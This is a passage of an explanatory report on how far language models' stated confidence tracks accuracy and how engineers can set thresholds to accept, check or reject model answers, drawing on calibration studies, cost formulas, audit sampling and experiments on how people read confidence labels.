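On medical topics left out of the training, the confidence one model, Qwen3.5-9B, reported correlated more closely with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident on questions it almost always got right, but also on many it almost always got wrong. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic topic left out of the training was easy multiplication, which closely resembles the harder multiplication and easy addition in the training set.

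The models trained on arithmetic lost this advantage on medical and MMLU-Pro questions, where their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the sources, confidence followed consistency more closely the less a question resembled the training questions. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and only later learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of question.

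#### A repeated error in a specialist field

Suppose a standards body has replaced a rule on sampling a dam's filter layer, but a model still gives the old one. Given four options, the model assigns the old rule a probability of 97 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent, so its consistency is about 0.88. If the old rule were still in force, the model's accuracy would be 97 per cent instead of 1 per cent, but its consistency would be the same. A confidence that follows consistency would therefore also be the same in both cases.

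Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions consistently in each of two fields, and states 90 per cent confidence in those answers. In a familiar field, 72 of the 80 might be right, which matches the stated confidence. In a specialist field where the model has learned more outdated or mistaken rules, only 48 might be right. An engineer who accepted the 80 answers in each field would get 8 errors in the first and 32 in the second. Asking again would reveal few of these errors, because the model would usually repeat the same answers.

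The confidence would still help with the other 20 questions, on which the model's answers vary. It could also save computation, because one run would give an engineer an estimate that otherwise takes many runs.

This conclusion may not hold for larger models or for models that reason before answering, because the study tested only small models that answered without reasoning. Reasoning might expose some repeated errors, such as a slip in a calculation, but it is less likely to reveal that a remembered rule is out of date.

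### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models that reason before answering, and reported better results in new subjects. The models state one confidence when they see the question and another after reasoning and answering. The first should estimate how often the model would solve the question, and the second how likely this particular answer is to be right.

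The training gives each number its own target. The model attempts a question $N$ times, and $\bar{y}$ is the share of attempts that succeed. For attempt $i$, which is right ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$), the reward is

$$R_i = y_i + f_i + \bigl[1-(p_i^{\text{before}}-\bar{y})^2\bigr]+\bigl[1-(p_i^{\text{after}}-y_i)^2\bigr],$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the reply follows the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts. The target for its first confidence is 0.75 in all eight, while the target for its second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two.

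Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models on three question sets from outside the training data, GPQA (graduate science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). The table compares the models' second confidence before and after calibration training. Before that training, they had learned only the format. The last column gives the Brier score for always stating the trained model's average accuracy as the confidence.

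| Question set and model | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score after | Brier score for average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 7B | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| GPQA, 30B | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
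| SimpleQA, 7B | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

ECE fell in every row, but the models improved in different ways. On GPQA, the smaller model mostly just lowered its confidence. It became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it would have had a slightly better Brier score by always stating 38 per cent. The larger model did get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE of 0.025 is very low, but this is partly luck, because with only 198 questions the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.035.

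On SimpleQA, the models' confidence was still far from their accuracy. Judging by its accuracy and ECE, the larger model's average confidence was between about 55 and 60 per cent on GPQA and apparently about 45 per cent on SimpleQA. Its accuracy was 53 percentage points lower on SimpleQA than on GPQA, but its confidence was only 10 to 16 points lower.

Matching each confidence to its own target seems to help in new subjects. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE was higher on all three sets for both models. For the larger model on GPQA, it was 0.143 instead of 0.025. They suggest that the model learns from the first confidence to recognise difficulty from the question alone, but they haven't tested this directly.

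### How the two findings fit together

The results of Yax and colleagues and of Finlay and colleagues are compatible, because a model's average confidence can move closer to its accuracy in a new subject even if the model still can't detect the errors it repeats. CALIBER's lower ECE could come from a general reduction in confidence, greater sensitivity to consistency, or an ability to detect repeated errors, but only the last would solve the problem in a specialist field.

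There is some reason to doubt that CALIBER teaches it. The training target for the model's confidence before reasoning is close to the one used in the ten-model study, where confidence in distant subjects mainly followed how consistent the model's answers were. On the new subjects, the smaller CALIBER model changed its confidence only a little after reasoning, raising it by an average of 5 points for right answers and lowering it by 3.6 for wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues ran each GPQA question 12 times, so they could measure the models' confidence in errors that recurred in every run, but they don't report this.

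### What a test in engineering would need to show

Neither study tested engineering as a new field. Yax and colleagues trained on MMLU-Pro topics that included engineering, and tested on computer science, history and philosophy. CARAT, the crystal-structure study, trained and tested its model on the same kind of question. A useful test would be to train a model without any engineering questions, then ask it questions from a field such as hydraulics, including some on clauses that have recently changed.

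The researchers should run each question perhaps 20 times and select those on which the model always gives the same answer. For these questions, agreement across samples is 100 per cent whether the answer is right or wrong. If the trained confidence is still higher for the right answers, the model has learned something that repeated runs can't show. An AUROC near 0.5 on these questions would mean that it hasn't. With 600 right answers and 100 wrong ones, chance alone would move the AUROC by up to about 0.06 either way, so 0.65 would be convincing but 0.53 would not.

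A test of whether confidence training helps on engineering questions should recalibrate the models with and without that training on the same few hundred marked questions, then compare how many errors remain among the same number of accepted answers from each. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole set wouldn't be enough to show that the training helped, because recalibrating a model without that training can also lower ECE.

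A firm that runs an open model could also add its own marked questions to the training. It would then have to test the model on topics left out of that training. Training on questions about concrete might make the model's confidence reliable on other questions about concrete, but the ten-model study gives little reason to expect the same for earthworks.

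## Deciding which answers to accept, check or reject

Whether an engineer should use, check or discard an answer depends on how likely it is to be right, how much effort a check would take and how much harm a mistake would do. The effort and the harm determine how accurate answers must be to use without checking. Testing the model on questions with known answers shows whether its confident answers are that accurate.

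### The cost threshold

Suppose an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, a check costs $c$ and finds any error, and acting on a wrong answer costs $L$. Accepting the answer unchecked costs $(1-q)L$ on average, and checking it costs $c$. Accepting is cheaper when $(1-q)L < c$, or

$$q > 1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

For the switchboard, looking up the clearance rule, confirming the layout and recording the result might cost 60 dollars of an engineer's time. If a wrong figure would mean moving the installed equipment for 6,000 dollars, the threshold is $1-60/6{,}000 = 0.99$. If a colleague would catch the mistake on the drawings and correcting them would cost 600 dollars, the threshold is 0.90. An answer with a 95 per cent chance of being right can therefore be accepted without checking in the second case but not in the first.

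The rule requires the actual chance that an answer is right, which may be far from the model's stated confidence. For example, only 80 per cent of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.99 might be right.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Average loss per answer if 99% are right | Average loss per answer if 80% are right | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 dollars | 0.90 | 6 | 120 | 60 |
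| 6,000 dollars | 0.99 | 60 | 1,200 | 60 |

If each mistake costs 6,000 dollars, an engineer who trusts a confidence of 0.99 expects accepting an answer to cost the same as checking it. Accepting actually costs 20 times as much as checking. In the telecommunications study, 27 per cent of the 12-billion-parameter model's answers in the "auto-accept" tier were wrong, so the average loss from accepting one would be 1,620 dollars.

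The trade-off between errors and withheld answers is older than language models, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, extends the rule to checks that miss some errors. If a checked answer still has a chance $r$ of being wrong, checking costs $c + rL$, and it is worthwhile only when

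$$q < 1-r-\frac{c}{L}.$$

If 2 per cent of checked answers are still wrong, the threshold in the 6,000-dollar case falls from 0.99 to 0.97, because a less reliable check is less worth paying for. The value of $r$ could also depend on the model's confidence, if a confident answer makes the person checking it less careful.

#### When to reject an answer

Sometimes it is cheaper to discard an answer than to check it. Let $w$ be the cost of working out the answer without the model. An engineer who checks first pays $c$, and also pays $w$ if the answer turns out to be wrong, for an average of $c+(1-q)w$. Starting again at once costs $w$. Checking first is therefore cheaper only when

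$$q > \frac{c}{w}.$$

If checking a beam calculation costs 60 dollars and redoing it costs 300, the engineer should reject, without checking them, answers with less than a 20 per cent chance of being right. In the switchboard example, looking up the rule also gives the correct figure, so rejecting an answer without checking it saves nothing. Including the cost of redoing the work, $w$, also changes the threshold for accepting an answer to $1-c/(L-w)$, where $c$ is the cost of checking and $L$ is the cost of a mistake. For the beam calculation, with a 6,000-dollar mistake, the threshold stays at about 0.99.

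#### When there is no time for every check

An engineer who can't check every answer should start with the one where a check would prevent the largest expected loss. Suppose one answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost 600 dollars, while another has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost 6,000. The expected losses are 60 and 120 dollars, so the engineer should check the second answer first, even though it is more likely to be right. If the checks take different amounts of time, the engineer should compare the expected loss each prevents per hour.

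*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument, and adds that a reviewer has to be able to do something about the error. In its test, which allowed time to review 20 per cent of the answers, ranking them by the chance of error alone did almost as well as the paper's own ranking on the main measure of exposure to wrong answers. But the two rankings caught different errors, and the benefit of the paper's ranking depended on the test's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer could fix.

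### Testing a threshold on known answers

To test a confidence threshold, an engineer needs questions from their own work with known answers. The model answers them with the prompt and settings the engineer plans to use, and the engineer grades the answers whose confidence reaches the threshold.

Suppose all $n$ of those answers are right. If the true error rate were $\eta$, the chance of seeing no error would be $(1-\eta)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below $\eta$, this chance has to be 5 per cent or less, which requires

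$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\eta)}.$$

For an error rate of 1 per cent, $n$ is 299. Lonkar derives this formula and gives about 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. The table also gives the number of answers needed if some are wrong.

| Cost threshold | Highest acceptable error rate | Answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
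| 0.99 | 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only answers that reach the confidence threshold count towards the 299 the engineer needs to mark. If 40 per cent of the model's answers reach it, the engineer has to ask roughly 750 questions.

A good threshold can easily fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, the chance of 299 answers without an error is $0.995^{299} \approx 0.22$. A longer test that allows one or two errors gives such a threshold a better chance of passing. The engineer has to choose the length in advance, because extending the test after each error until the figures look acceptable makes a false pass more likely.

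At 60 dollars per check, 299 checks cost nearly 18,000 dollars. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent and a mistake costs 6,000 dollars, accepting an answer without checking it saves 60 dollars but loses 30 on average through errors. The engineer would have to accept about 600 answers to recover the cost of the test. The engineer can avoid most of this cost by running the test during ordinary work, recording the model's confidence while still checking every answer, because those checks would have been made anyway.

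#### Related questions and several thresholds

The formula treats each answer as an independent trial. Lonkar warns that treating pages from one bank statement, or invoices that share a supplier's template, as independent can make the result look much more certain than it is. In engineering, 300 questions about the same 30 clauses carry a similar risk. A model that recalls one clause incorrectly may get all ten questions about it wrong, and even a model that answers all 300 correctly could fail on a 31st clause.

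An engineer who tries several thresholds on the same answers and keeps the best one also needs a stricter test, because trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Zong and colleagues tried 101 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and divided the permitted 5 per cent risk of a false pass equally among them. With that correction, showing an error rate below 1 per cent requires 758 answers without an error. The engineer can instead choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on another.

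Zong and colleagues applied the correction to GPT-5 mini on PopQA, using about 2,850 questions with known answers. With an error limit of 10 per cent, no threshold passed, so the method rejected every answer. With a limit of 20 per cent, it accepted between 16 and 25 per cent of new answers, depending on the prompt, and 13 to 17 per cent of those were wrong. Under one prompt, even the most confident sixth of the answers had an error rate of 14 per cent. Only very small groups could have met the 10 per cent limit, and these would have had too few answers to provide the evidence needed to pass.

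For numerical ranges, conformal prediction plays a similar role, with its own minimum numbers of known answers.

### When to repeat the test

A confidence threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit on one mix of questions can exceed that limit on another. Suppose 95 per cent of the accepted answers in a test are definitions, of which 0.5 per cent are wrong, and the other 5 per cent are values from code tables, of which 8 per cent are wrong. The overall error rate is about 0.9 per cent, just under a limit of 1 per cent. If half the accepted answers on a job are code values and the rest are definitions, the same model and threshold give an error rate of 4.25 per cent. At 6,000 dollars per mistake, the average loss per accepted answer rises from about 53 dollars to 255 dollars.

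Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this effect in three small open models. They set one threshold for all questions and then changed the mix of question groups. Errors exceeded the intended limit in up to 47 per cent of trials.

As a remedy, the researchers set separate thresholds for different subjects and levels of difficulty. On a set of school science questions, this kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of those two models declined every question and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group. Separate thresholds also require enough questions with known answers in each group, and the researchers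 left out any group with fewer than 30.

A new prompt requires a new test because it can change both the answers and their confidence scores. In Salem and colleagues' experiments, recalibrating on answers to the new prompt brought the error rate back within the limit. A new model also requires a new test, even if it is more accurate, because the same confidence score can correspond to a different error rate. The engineer should therefore record the exact model version, prompt and reasoning setting with each test result.

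Occasional random checks are a weak substitute for a new test. Suppose an update raises the error rate among accepted answers to 5 per cent, and the engineer checks one accepted answer in 20. The engineer would need 59 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. By then the engineer would have accepted about 1,180 answers, of which about 59 would be wrong. Random checks are still useful for detecting unannounced changes, but after a known change the engineer should run a full test before relying on the threshold again.

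### Estimating accuracy with random checks

Random checks can also show how accurate a whole batch of answers is. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues at Texas A&M and Marquette studied how to use a model's stated confidence for this purpose. They first measured how well calibrated the confidence was by giving ten models up to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and eight models 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that includes images. On MMLU-Pro, each model gave the letter of its answer, a justification of at most 30 words and a probability from 1 to 100 that the answer was right.

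On MMLU-Pro, answers with higher confidence were usually right more often, but several models were strongly overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated. On the questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by up to 59.6 percentage points, and their accuracy ranged from 27.2 to 63.5 per cent. Even Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10.1 points, with an expected calibration error of 0.108. An engineer who tests a confidence threshold on written questions should therefore test it again before using it on drawings.

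#### Sampling within confidence groups

Choi and colleagues then used confidence only to sort the answers into groups. Suppose a model gives 8,000 answers, 7,200 with high confidence and 800 with low confidence. The engineer checks 100 random answers from each group, and finds 85 right in the first and 40 in the second. The estimated accuracy of the whole batch is

$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.805.$$

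The plain average of the 200 checks, 62.5 per cent, would be far too low, because low-confidence answers make up half the checks but only a tenth of the batch. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_{j}\pi_j\hat{\theta}_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is group $j$'s share of all the answers and $\hat{\theta}_j$ is the share of its checked answers that are right. The stated confidence doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't have to be calibrated. If the model had labelled the two groups 99 and 95 per cent instead of 90 and 30, the estimate would be the same.

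The estimate's precision depends on how the engineer divides the 200 checks between the two groups. Checking 100 answers in each group gives a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points in this example. Dividing the checks in proportion to the groups' sizes, 180 and 20, reduces it to about 2.6 points, because more checks go to the group that contains most of the answers.

Choi and colleagues found a larger difference for GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions was 80.5 per cent. They simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when they drew equal numbers of answers from each group, and 2.46 points when they drew numbers proportional to group size. The best possible division of the 200 answers among the groups reduced the error only to 2.41 points, and it requires knowing in advance how much accuracy varies within each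 group.

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding equal sampling. By calculation, checking 200 answers drawn at random from the whole batch, without grouping them, would have given a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling within confidence groups was about as precise as 250 such checks, so using the model's confidence gave the same benefit as about 50 extra checks, a useful but modest gain.

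#### Why a good estimate doesn't certify an answer

If an audit of 200 answers from a set of 8,000 finds that 80.5 per cent are right, the 7,800 unchecked ones contain about 1,520 errors, which the audit doesn't identify. A manager can use the result to judge whether a model is good enough for a class of work, or how much rework to budget for, but an engineer about to use one unchecked answer knows only how often answers in its group are right.

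Choi and colleagues also calculate the possible range of the batch's accuracy without assuming anything about the unchecked answers. Suppose 161 of the 200 checked answers are right. The accuracy of the batch could then be anywhere from 2 per cent, if every unchecked answer is wrong, to 99.5 per cent, if every one is right. Random sampling makes values near either extreme very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether any particular unchecked answer is right.

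The results for each group can still help the engineer apply the cost threshold. If only 85 per cent of 180 checked answers in the high-confidence group are right, the engineer can rule out accepting that group when a mistake costs 6,000 dollars. Justifying acceptance takes more evidence, because even 180 right answers out of 180 would not show that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

### A second model as judge

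Instead of checking answers themselves, people can use a second model to judge them. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs on each question set. They described each judge by two rates: $s$, the share of right answers it accepts, and $a$, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts a share $v$ of all the answers, the accuracy of the batch is

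$$\theta = \frac{v-a}{s-a}.$$

People still have to check some answers to estimate $s$ and $a$. When the two rates are close together, small errors in estimating them produce a large error in $\theta$. Choi and colleagues compared how many human checks this method needs with how many are needed to estimate accuracy directly from a random sample. Using the judge reduced the number of human checks in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Even those six results are optimistic, because the comparison excludes the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test the judge.

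A judge can look accurate without being useful. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, but a judge that accepted everything would have scored 80.5 per cent. Using it would have required about four times as many human checks as a random sample. The best of the six pairs, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, reduced human checks by about 31 per cent. After adding the cost of running the judge, that pair saved money if a human check cost more than 9 cents, compared with 21.55 dollars for the weakest pair.

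An engineer is more likely to ask a second model about one answer than about a whole batch. On the questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 per cent of right answers and 40.2 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and a judge with these rates accepts it. The chance then rises to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.844}{0.8 \times 0.844 + 0.2 \times 0.402} \approx 0.89.$$

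That is a real improvement, but it doesn't reach the 0.90 threshold for a 600-dollar mistake, let alone 0.99. The judge also rejects about one in six correct answers, which someone then has to check unnecessarily.

### Stating the costs in the prompt

An engineer could also state the rewards and penalties in the prompt and let the model choose whether to answer. Zong and colleagues tested this in I-CALM, a set of experiments that the section on measurement partly described. The main prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one and gave 0.4 for "I don't know". If $q$ is the chance of being right, answering has the higher expected score when $q-(1-q) > 0.4$, which means when $q$ is above 70 per cent.

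Whenever the model declined, it also had to give its best guess, so that the researchers could check whether the answers it withheld would have been wrong. They compared three prompts. The second added the reward for "I don't know", and the third also added the list of principles mentioned earlier. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, but the paper's appendix gives GPT-5.5's identifier for this model, so it isn't certain which of the two ran. The last column scores every row by the main prompt's payoffs.

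| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Errors withheld | Right answers kept | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for right and wrong answers only | 85% | 49% | 25% | 96% | 8 |
| With 0.4 points for "I don't know" | 69% | 42% | 48% | 90% | 24 |
| With the principles as well | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 34 |
| Always "I don't know" (calculated) | 0% | – | 100% | 0% | 40 |

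Each addition to the prompt made the model withhold more errors than right answers, so it wasn't declining at random. But even with the full prompt, only 64.5 per cent of its answers were right. Answering was worthwhile only above 70 per cent, so the model would have scored higher by always declining.

A threshold applied outside the model did better. For the prompt with the reward but no principles, Zong and colleagues found that limiting errors to 20 per cent meant accepting only answers with at least 0.88 confidence. On new questions, this threshold accepted 25 per cent of answers, of which 17 per cent were wrong. By the same payoffs, that comes to about 47 points per 100 questions. The prompt did better in some other comparisons. When both methods accepted the same share of answers, the full prompt had a lower error rate than the threshold for Llama-3-8B (52 against 57 per cent) and almost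 the same rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

#### Models barely respond to larger penalties

The size of the penalty also had little effect on the model's decisions. When Zong and colleagues raised the deduction for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, the minimum chance of being right that justified answering rose from 70 to 99.4 per cent. The model still answered 69 per cent of the questions, and 42.5 per cent of its answers were wrong. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points had more effect, but the model still answered about 43 per cent of the questions (a calculated figure), even though a correct answer earned only 1 point.

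*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect on models' stated confidence or their decisions to answer. The study tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, 1 point for a right answer and none for declining. Telling the models explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

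The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the threshold to their stated confidence, accepting an answer only if its confidence was at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for a penalty of $\lambda$. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. But all ten scores were still below zero, so never answering would have been better. The stated confidence was too high for the threshold to work. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average confidence of 0.89 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50. An engineer has to correct the confidence first or set the threshold using questions with known answers.

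*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests why a model's decision to answer may add little information beyond its confidence. The study measured a model's confidence in an answer, then let the model either give that answer to an imaginary user or decline. Confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because a model can decline the questions on which it is least confident yet fail to decline more questions when mistakes become more serious.

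#### Questions that should be declined

Sometimes declining is right whatever the model knows, as with the switchboard question that leaves out the layout. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had contradictory premises or lacked necessary information. They gave each question its own cost of error, based on language models' comparisons of how serious the consequences would be, and checked some of these judgements against people's. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ and a needless refusal costs $C$, a model should answer when

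$$q \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

With the 2-point penalty for refusing that Lei and colleagues used, answering requires 67 per cent confidence if an error loses 8 points and 97 per cent if it loses 98.

More accurate models didn't reliably score better overall. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 per cent of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 62 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62 per cent of the answerable questions correctly and declined 92 per cent of the unanswerable ones. It had the highest overall score, 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking depends on the share of unanswerable questions, which was half in this test, and few sets of real questions have that many.

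These models ran without extended reasoning. When Lei and colleagues turned reasoning on for four models, all four answered more of the answerable questions correctly but declined fewer of the unanswerable ones. The overall score rose slightly for one model, barely changed for two and fell for the fourth. An engineer testing a threshold should therefore include some questions with missing details and count any definite answer to them as an error.

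### Chains of answers

Engineers often use one answer to work out the next. A model might estimate the load on a column, then the bearing capacity of the soil, the size of the footing and the reinforcement. If a job takes ten such answers, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

For the whole chain to have a 95 per cent chance of being right, each answer would need a 99.5 per cent chance of being right. Raising the chain's chance to 99 per cent would require 99.9 per cent for each answer.

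Errors in a chain may not be independent. They tend to occur together if the same misunderstanding causes them all. The chance that the whole chain is right could be as low as 50 per cent if the errors never occur together, or as high as 95 per cent if they always do. The engineer can avoid this uncertainty by testing whole chains instead of single answers. If 59 independent chains all finish without an error, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of chains go wrong.

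A chain of answers can need a check even if each answer would pass alone. Suppose a chain has ten answers, each 95 per cent likely to be right, a wrong final result costs 600 dollars and a check costs 60. Each answer is above the 90 per cent threshold for accepting it unchecked, but if errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 60 per cent of the time, and the average loss is about 240 dollars. A single 60-dollar check of the final result, such as an independent calculation of whether a footing can carry its load, would cost much less than that. If no such check exists, checking all ten answers would cost 600 dollars, which is more than it would save. If a wrong result cost 6,000 dollars instead, the average loss would be about 2,400 dollars, and checking all ten would be worthwhile.

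The answers in a chain are rarely equally reliable, so the engineer should look for the least reliable one first. If nine answers each have a 99 per cent chance of being right and the tenth, the soil's bearing capacity, has only a 70 per cent chance, the chain is right about 64 per cent of the time. Checking the bearing capacity raises this to about 91 per cent, while checking any one of the other nine instead would raise it by less than one percentage point.

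## How people judge a model's answer

To use the threshold in the previous section, an engineer needs to know how often the model is right on similar questions. Most users don't know this, so they judge whether to believe an answer by reading it and its explanation. Even well-calibrated confidence helps only if the reader sees it, understands it and acts on it.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

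*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can estimate a model's accuracy from what it writes. In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

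In the first experiment, 122 people read each model's default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that Steyvers and colleagues had prompted the models to write in a particular tone, opening with words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the estimates where the tone matched the model's confidence. A further experiment with 81 people used a different prompt to change the tone, so the table gives two results for matched wording for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

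| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 and 0.158 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 and 0.68 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 and 0.195 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 and 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

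The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the default explanations did so only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They judged the answers better when the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence, but still not as well as the model's confidence did.

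As with the software questions described earlier, the choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions so that high and low model confidence were about equally common, which left an unusually large share of hard questions. GPT-4o mini was right on 85 per cent of the 5,000 trivia questions they started with, but on only 63 per cent of the 336 they used.

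The results for matched wording are also somewhat optimistic. Nobody in the study read a series of explanations whose tone always matched the model's confidence, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between tones using the same estimates they then scored. For GPT-3.5, the best cutoffs used "not sure" for confidence up to 65 per cent and "sure" for confidence above 75 per cent. When averaged over all the cutoffs tried in the second experiment, readers' ECE was 0.20 and their AUROC was 0.65, both still better than with the default explanations.

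Judging the model better did not lead people to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them. An engineer who can look up a clause or redo a calculation might benefit more from the same warning, but the study didn't test professionals.

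#### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest. An engineer who asks a model for a fuller justification may therefore become more confident in the answer without getting better at judging whether it is right.

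Changing a model's tone can also introduce errors. In one test, GPT-3.5 had to choose what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and it correctly chose velocity. When the researchers prompted it to explain why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together. Showing a separate confidence figure next to the ordinary explanation would avoid this problem.

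#### Evidence from later studies

All three models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a leading model of 2026. Newer models may explain their answers differently, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to them. But later studies of related questions suggest that people still find it hard to judge an AI system's answers.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0 per cent of a difficult task right alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76 per cent of the time. If it was as accurate on these questions, people were too sceptical of it overall, because they would have done much better by accepting every answer.

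People can also trust a model too much. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants typically accepted answers from an assistant that the researchers had set up to mislead them. Their average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5.

### What people think a confidence label means

Showing people a model's confidence directly can have only a small effect on how they judge its answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, medicine or physics. The physics question asked for the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block under a force of 4 newtons. Some people saw the right answer, 2 metres per second squared, and others saw 8, the result of multiplying force by mass instead of dividing.

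Some answers showed the chatbot's confidence, such as a "high" or "low" label or 85 or 30 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The ratings for right and wrong answers differed by about the same small amount. Each person saw only one answer, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a label after using it for a month.

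Interviews with eight AI users suggest that the effect is weak partly because people interpret percentages differently. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". An engineer who reads 85 per cent this way would skip a check that the figure should have prompted. A clearer label would give the evidence behind the figure, for example "34 of the last 40 answers like this one were right".

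### Learning from feedback

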